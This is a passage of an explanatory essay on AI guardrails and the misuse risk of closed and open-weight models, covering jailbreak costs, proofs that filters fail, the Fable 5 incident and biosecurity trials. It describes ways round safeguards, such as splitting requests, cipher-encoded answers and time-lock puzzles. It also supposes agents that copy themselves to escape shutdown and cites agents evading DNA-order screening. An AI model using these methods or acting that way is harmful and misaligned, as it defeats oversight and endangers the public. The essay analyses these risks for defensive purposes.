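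The yearly factor of 4.2 is probably too high for fine-tuning. It combines chips that get 1.4 times cheaper with training methods and data that get 3 times more efficient. Someone training a new model can use every improvement in design and data since the old one came out, but someone tampering with the old model has to work with its existing design and training, and benefits mainly from cheaper chips and any better fine-tuning methods. If only chips improved, a circumvention cost of about $27,000 today would be enough to stay above $10,000 for three years. Training from scratch would still get 4.2 times cheaper each year, but a $10 million model would cost about $135,000 to train after three years, well above the attacker's budget.

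These corrections make the outlook for large models less bleak. With a *k* of 1 and a starting cost of $200, tampering with a 700-billion-weight model would cost $20,000 today. The cost would stay above $10,000 for about six months if it fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, and for about two years if it fell by a factor of 1.4 a year.

A price of $10,000 would stop many curious or impulsive people, but probably not a group that can afford the laboratory and staff to produce a pathogen. It also would not stop anyone who could download an equally capable model from a developer that had not filtered its data, because they would not need to pay either *C* or *T*.

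## Why do safety researchers doubt guardrails, even on closed models?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private avoids most of the problems of open-weight models, although letting customers fine-tune the model may weaken its guardrails. The developer can also put classifiers around the model, monitor how people use it and close accounts. Many researchers still doubt that this is enough. Some have published proofs that certain guardrails must fail, and others point to how often people have bypassed guardrails in practice.

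### Harmful requests made of harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter can judge every request correctly and still fail. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of its parts is a routine for encrypting files, which a backup program might also contain. Someone could ask for each part in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards.

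This takes some skill because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, although Glukhov and colleagues add that the model might supply some of the plan. A filter that catches only undisguised requests therefore still stops the people who understand their task least.

Glukhov and colleagues propose treating misuse as a computer security problem, rather than concluding that guardrails are pointless. In computer security, nobody expects to recognise every malicious act in isolation, and access controls and user monitoring limit the damage. To guard against biological attacks, RAND (2026), an American research organisation, similarly recommends systems that detect dangerous combinations of actions that each look harmless. It also recommends that companies and governments share warning signs. Otherwise, an attacker could take each part of a request to a different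 company, or take the most revealing part to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

The same paper proves that a filter on a model's answers must block everything if it is never to let forbidden content through. Suppose the filter should block a text *x*, and let *g* be a reversible way of rewriting text, such as a cipher. A user who can undo *g* learns as much from *g*(*x*) as from *x*, so the filter should block *g*(*x*) as well. But the filter has no access to the user's choice of *g*, and for any innocent answer, some *g* turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer, so the filter would have to block that answer too.

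The proof assumes that the model can carry out any rewriting the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues admitted that this was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in arithmetic, but it has become more plausible as models have improved. The proof also requires the filter to be perfect, so it matters less in practice. A real filter can block answers it can't interpret, and few ordinary users would mind losing them.

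A filter can also read the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues object that, by Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computing, no general method can tell from a program's text whether it will behave in a forbidden way. The theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory, and antivirus software is useful despite facing the same difficulty.

### Filters weaker than the model

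A classifier has to check every request, so developers make it much smaller and faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this difference in computing power can let harmful prompts through. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a fixed amount of computation that nobody can shorten. If the puzzle hides a harmful instruction, a model with enough time can solve it and follow the instruction, while a classifier that runs significantly faster cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

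The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers consider likely but have not proved. Innocent prompts must vary enough that harmful ones can be hidden among them. Most importantly, the model must solve the puzzle and follow the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that it is contrived. They have shown that a prompt filter alone cannot make some models safe, but not whether any model on sale is one of them. They do warn that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

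A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that nobody can easily recognise the harm by reading the answer. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The paper notes that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are somewhere in between, because some of them look like ordinary research.

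Both theorems concern filters that work without using the model's internals. The developer of a closed model can inspect those internals and train the model to refuse. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot provide safety by themselves, and leading developers already combine them with refusal training and monitoring.

### Attackers adapt, and so can developers

Once a developer releases a guarded model, attackers can study it for as long as they like. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, warns that attackers' techniques are becoming more sophisticated. Anthropic added guardrails to stop its Fable 5 model from helping with cyberattacks, but security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone got past them almost at once.

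Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

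The order gave no reason beyond national security, but the issue was Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around them. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

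Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the flaw. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new guardrails and agreed that both were extremely strong.

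Schneier and Anthropic may both be right, because some jailbreaks unlock far more than others. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Outside testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. The company still expected someone to find one eventually, and suspected that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks.

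After the dispute, Anthropic proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. In one example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021, would have been serious at that time but would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released the first version of a common framework, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

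The repair took about two and a half weeks, with the model offline and the government involved. Developers cannot always count on that much notice, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak has no reason to report it. Anthropic now pays for a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock and invites security researchers to submit what they find. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it says has hurt it with customers.

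### Too strict or too lax

In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the suspension as confirmation of a complaint he and Katie Conrad had made in January 2024. They had written that almost any guardrail must avoid being either too restrictive or too permissive, and that "None thus far have done this effectively." Marcus considers the problem inherent in systems that work by predicting the next word, and he thinks the only options are to restrict language models until someone invents a better technology or to live with the consequences.

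Part of the difficulty is that when malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more innocent requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking only 0.1% of innocent requests. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones.

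Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests about computer security into four groups, from clearly harmful to clearly benign, and block a large share of the probably harmless ones as a safety margin. A wider margin annoys more users, but a minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests that were probably harmless.

Anthropic began with an even wider safety margin in biology, deliberately blocking almost all questions on the subject at launch, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its classifiers follow a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. By August it had rewritten the rules to allow more innocent uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and the design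 of molecules remain blocked.

That is a large improvement on one side of Marcus's dilemma. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduced safety. Blocked users also now get an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, so mistaken blocks do less harm to innocent people, and attackers get only what the weaker model can provide.

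### How closed models perform in tests

The broadest government evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff pose as attackers to test developers' guardrails. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the staff found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered prohibited questions about as accurately as similar models with no guardrails.

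Jailbreaking now takes much more effort, however. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the earlier model, but over seven hours and a new technique on the later one. A novice would probably need much longer.

The improvement is uneven. AISI found much weaker protection outside biology, and some recent models still failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. More capable models were hardly any safer, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work the developer put in, so companies with weak guardrails could improve them by putting more work into them.

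*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend on each model to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest subject. An attacker who finds Grok good enough has no reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5, so strong guardrails on the best model only keep attackers from abilities that the weakly guarded models lack.

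More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which reports how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for biological weapons were higher, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least.

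These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that two models withstood its testing, because Gray Swan counts single successes, while FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that work reliably, and the two tested different models. Gray Swan draws its attacks from competitions among people who practise breaking models, so an ordinary user would probably succeed less often.

### Why imperfect guardrails can still work

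Even if an attack succeeds only 1% or 2% of the time, the attacker can try again, so the defender's chances depend on what happens after a failed attempt. The toy model below shows why, using made-up numbers.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that each failed attempt also has a probability *c* = 0.05 of getting the account closed. The attacker continues until one of the two happens, so the chance that an account produces a success before it is gone is

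*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%.

An account lasts about 20 attempts on average, and an attacker needs about 35 accounts for an even chance of at least one success. The guardrail is no harder to break than before, but attacking it now takes much more effort and gives the developer many chances to notice.

If an attacker has downloaded the model's weights, nobody can stop them by closing an account. A program can automatically make the 693 attempts needed for a 50% chance of getting past the guardrails, though the attacker would probably remove the guardrails instead.

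The result depends heavily on *p*. At the rates that Gray Swan measured, closing accounts helps much less:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for even odds if nobody closes accounts | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (toy model) | 693 | 2% | 35 |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical) | 50 | 22% | 3 |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra, biological) | 24 | 37% | 2 |
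| 6.2% (Gemini 4 Neon, biological) | 11 | 57% | 1 |

Success here means getting one prohibited answer, and a serious project would need many. At a success rate of 2.9%, an attacker who needed ten answers would lose about 17 accounts on average. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can get later answers with almost no difficulty until the developer notices.

Real attempts to break a model's guardrails are not independent of one another. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in its public testing, an average of more than 1,200 each, and that 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 1,200 would have broken a model. Only 1,179 people did, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Some of the others surely sent only a few messages, but skill and reusable techniques must explain much of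 the difference. The guardrails may have stopped most participants completely while barely slowing the most skilled.

A developer cannot simply raise *c*, because many blocked requests come from innocent people. If each blocked request had a 5% chance of closing the account, a biologist wrongly blocked 20 times would have a 64% chance of losing hers. Developers therefore have to look at the pattern of requests before they act, which takes staff and time. No published test measures how often developers catch someone. RAND also points out that different attackers call for different defences. Restricting access may stop a lone individual, but a state programme can work around barriers and may respond only to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

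### Knowing who the user is

Under tiered access, a developer gives the public a heavily guarded model and offers verified users a less restricted one. One purpose is to make it harder to get many accounts. Getting thirty-five is much harder if each requires proof that the user works at a hospital or a security company than if each takes only an email address.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example, since they differ mainly in their guardrails and in who may use them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives professionals in that field access to models with more permissive rules for biology. Such programmes discourage attackers and ease the dilemma Marcus describes. A request to examine a toxin could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. If most drug developers have verified accounts, the AI company can keep its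 public model strict without hindering research as much.

The check is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. A verified scientist may have bad intentions, and a criminal may steal the scientist's password. Anthropic could not check nationality in June, which also shows how little a company may know about its ordinary users. Independent researchers, and people in countries where the developer has no partners, may find it hard to qualify. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, it went first to some American organisations. People these programmes turn away have more reason to use an unguarded open-weight model.

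### Stolen weights

Classifiers, account checks and tiered access all run on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. The only guardrail left is refusal training, which is cheap to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft, though a careful thief would try to leave no trace.

A recent AISI experiment indicates what a thief could do with a stolen model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the guardrails of several OpenAI models and told them to take over part of a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The task was easier because no security staff were watching the network and a configuration error gave the models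 a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models' target was its research division. AI developers have to defend broadly similar networks, though theirs probably have much stronger security. So as unguarded models get better at breaking into networks, they may make it easier to steal the next model's weights.

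Developers have one advantage, because large model files are slow to steal. Kimi K2 takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed. If a leading closed model is the same size and its developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the file would take almost six days, and security staff might notice. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can carry the file out on a storage drive.

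Theft also matters less once an open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities, because few people would then gain anything from the stolen one. Suppose this takes six months, and four developers have comparable closed models, each with a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in that time is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. A government that stole the weights might also keep them for itself, whereas a criminal or an activist could publish them online.

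## How much harm do unguarded models add?

An unguarded model adds harm only if it lets people do harmful things they could not otherwise have done, or do them more easily. This added harm, beyond what people could already do with other tools, is called marginal risk. The argument's fourth premise, that guardrails on one model do not restrain the users of another, does not establish how large that risk is.

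Marginal risk also determines how much harm guardrails on closed models can prevent. If an unguarded model gives an attacker little more than a search engine would, a refusal from an equally capable closed model prevents little harm. A developer therefore can't consistently claim both that its own guardrails are essential and that unguarded models of the same ability are harmless.

### Six questions about a new model

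Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment of marginal risk into six questions, to be answered separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
2. How much of this harm happens already, without open-weight models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open-weight models add to the harm?
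5. How easily could people defend against the addition?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

One of their examples is sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. Individuals or online groups make most of them, targeting people they know or public figures. People were already making such images with Photoshop before today's AI, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used earlier technology to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media companies can take down known images, but the software that makes them runs on home computers.

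Open image models make this worse because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, then share it with people who have no editing skills. Defence is difficult because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, though websites can remove models made for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues also assume that people will keep misusing the models already released, even if later ones have strong protection. They conclude that the marginal risk is considerable.

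They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model for this. Older tools did similar work, and defenders could use the new models too. But they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful, because GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

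### Small steps add up

The answer also depends on the point of comparison. When the developer Reflection AI released the weights of its first model, Beam, in November 2026, it rated the model's biological risk as "Limited". This means, in part, that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores of 13 open-weight models on four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation:

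| Test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, but only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2, so it adds little to what people could already download. All 13 models beat the expert reference score, though, so Beam would look far more significant compared with a world that had no such models.

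Suppose *H*₀ is the expected harm before any release and *H*ᵢ the expected harm after release number *i*. The marginal risk of each release is *H*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ₋₁, and *n* releases together add

(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋₁) = *H*ₙ − *H*₀.

If each release raises the expected harm by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though no single developer adds much. Wallace and colleagues warn of such a sequence and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

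### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out what a skilled attacker could make it do. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train an equivalent model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without reducing its general abilities. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

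They compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, OpenAI's closed model, that rarely refused biology requests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from the browser and the loss of refusals. Training on hacking puzzles made little difference, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

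According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model fell short of the "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, but its method was stricter than counting refusals. The method was also strict because Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

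The reassuring result in hacking soon became outdated. In July 2026, CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, described a British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a simulated 32-step attack, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its guardrails did not stop it from trying to write exploits. Moonshot published the model's weights later that month.

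### Can a novice make a virus with a chatbot's help?

A high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

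Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

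Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this could also be chance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers monitored.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had any effect from cutting people's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them, but far fewer did, so the trial was too small to narrow this range. At the completion rate they saw without models, the trial had only a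 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

So the trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence against a moderate one. The participants' difficulties may explain why the effect was not larger. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph to them.

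Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the project harder, but more practised users or better software might get more out of the same models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The older result is still somewhat relevant to downloadable models, because Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than o3, one of the models in the trial. Downloadable models have improved since then.

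### Advice and hand work

Models help much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological problems as novices with only the internet. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but novices who could use o3 in the trial struggled to assemble DNA.

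A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a project has several steps that all have to succeed, with independent probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The chance of completing it is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Since no probability can exceed 1, improving step *i* can multiply *P* by at most 1/*p*ᵢ. If a novice already has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan, perfect advice can at most double the overall chance. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the central laboratory work, so improving that step could raise the overall chance up to fifteenfold. Most of the possible gain is therefore in laboratory work, where models have so far made the least difference.

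Automation could change this. In an experiment from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a procedure and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. An attacker would still need access to such a robot and the materials to stock it, but the materials may also become easier to obtain. The biosecurity review reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at evading the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA.

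The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but their trial included few experienced people. A study of novices may therefore miss the group that unguarded models help most.

### Where the harm is already visible

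The clearest realised harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. They draw partly on the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet. The barriers that protect against biological weapons, such as the need for a laboratory and rare materials, don't apply because the model's output is itself the harm. One modified model can also serve any number of offenders. Kapoor and colleagues add that the volume of synthetic images could overwhelm the police.

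It is harder to tell how much open-weight models contribute to cybercrime. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of criminals and other attackers using existing models to write phishing messages or attack code. OpenAI could document misuse of its closed models because it sees what its customers do. Private use of open-weight models leaves no such record, so published cases will probably overrepresent closed models even if criminals use both equally. Casper and colleagues point to open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These models suggest there is demand, but they don't show how many crimes they have made possible.

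The evidence on terrorism has the same gap. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 tools and caused more than 70 deaths. The count covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't measure how much harm unguarded models added. It also doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

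The organisation also tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the results in CTC Sentinel. The testers ran equivalent web searches and graded only what each model added. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond the search results. Two models without guardrails complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

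Removing a model's guardrails helps an attacker more on some subjects than others. Models in the test refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so a model that never refuses would answer about five times as many. They already complied with about two-thirds of requests on topics such as avoiding detection, so removing every refusal would increase compliance there by only half. Models also complied with 42% of requests when the user claimed to be a researcher, compared with 17% when the user made the same requests but admitted wanting to cause harm. An attacker who can lie convincingly therefore gains less from an unguarded model than one who cannot.

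### What a quiet record can prove

Some researchers conclude from all this that knowledge was never the main obstacle to catastrophic attacks. They argue that a lack of practical skill and materials still stops most people, and that limited computing power restricts what they can do with a downloaded model. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and generative AI has made them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion about stripped models, because they are also cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and nobody monitors them.

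Computing power is a weaker barrier than the other two because getting instructions or help with a failed experiment takes very little of it, though running thousands of agents for months takes a lot.

Other researchers give more weight to rare disasters, a risk that may not be visible in the record until one happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 1% and that unguarded models raised it to 2%. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 90% to 82%. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the risk had not doubled. If such an attack killed a million people, the extra percentage point would mean 10,000 additional expected deaths a year, far more than the total in the terrorism tracker.

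This reasoning shows only that the danger could be large, which is also true of many other technologies. Trials are a better guide to the danger than the absence of attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold effect. The trial's upper estimate for a typical task was about half that effect, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

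A single trial is also easier to interpret than a forecast that combines the number of would-be attackers, their skills and their access to materials. A model that greatly helped novices would still add little danger if almost none of them wanted to make a pathogen. Slight help to trained biologists could matter more, because they are closer to succeeding without it.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

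Some of the danger may come from the models themselves. An AI agent might damage computers or acquire money and access in ways its user did not intend. If the agent runs on a closed model, the developer can stop it by no longer serving the model. If it runs on downloaded weights, only someone who controls the computer can stop it, and the user may not want to or may not notice the problem in time.

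The most serious case is an agent that copies itself to other machines. A connection carrying 100 megabytes a second could transfer the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2's compressed weights in less than an hour and a half. The agent would also have to pay for powerful computers or break into them. Cloud companies could shut down the copies they found, but they would have to find every copy to stop the agent. An agent with few computers could do only limited damage, and defenders could use stronger models against it.

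In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues excluded scenarios of AI taking control from their analysis, calling them speculative. Reflection AI now assesses loss of control alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks, and rated Beam "Limited" on all four. Such ratings describe a model at release, but people can later fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. An agent built on the same weights may then become harder to contain, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

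## What can be done with the time guardrails buy?

If guardrails can only delay misuse, their value depends partly on what people do in the meantime. Delaying a kind of attack by a year spares the people it would have harmed that year, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. The delay is worth far more if people use it to make the attack harder or less damaging.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already started.

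Toner was answering proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building guardrails. She accepts that AI might one day help someone kill thousands or millions of people, but objects that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling, so the controls would have to cover ever more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

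Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out. They could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner still supports limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, because they make the buffer end later. Better forecasts would make the buffer start earlier. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

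### What has to be ready, and when

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what people could do with the time. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Guardrails and release decisions act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three by discouraging the harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. Against cyberattacks on a hospital's power supply, for example, governments could cooperate to catch the attackers, the electricity company could fix its software, and the hospital could install a backup generator.

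A defence helps fully only if it is ready before unguarded models catch up. Let *W* be the warning that defenders get before a closed model with the capability comes out, *L* the lag until an open-weight model matches it, and *D* the time it takes to put the defence in place. The defence is ready in time if

*D* ≤ *W* + *L*.

Without the closed model's guardrails, attackers could use that model from the day of its release, and the buffer would be only *W*.

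Most defences arrive gradually, so one that is unfinished when the buffer ends still gives some protection. If *N* software flaws need fixing and people fix *r* a month, the share fixed by the end of the buffer is *r*(*W* + *L*)/*N*, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the repair rate therefore fixes as many flaws as doubling the buffer, and it needs no agreement with foreign AI developers.

### Early access for defenders

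To repair a program, someone first has to find the flaw and report it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers check the report, write a fix, called a patch, and release it in an update, which users then have to install. By convention, whoever found the flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner.

In April 2026, Anthropic began using its restricted Mythos Preview model to speed up the first step. About 50 partners in Project Glasswing used the model to search their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company later added about 150 more organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. OpenAI gives defenders early access to its models through a similar programme called Daybreak.

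An earlier Claude model had helped Mozilla fix 22 security flaws in version 148 of its Firefox browser. Two versions later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Elsewhere, people have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own searches brought the total to about 135,000 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by then, though one patch may fix several flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations.

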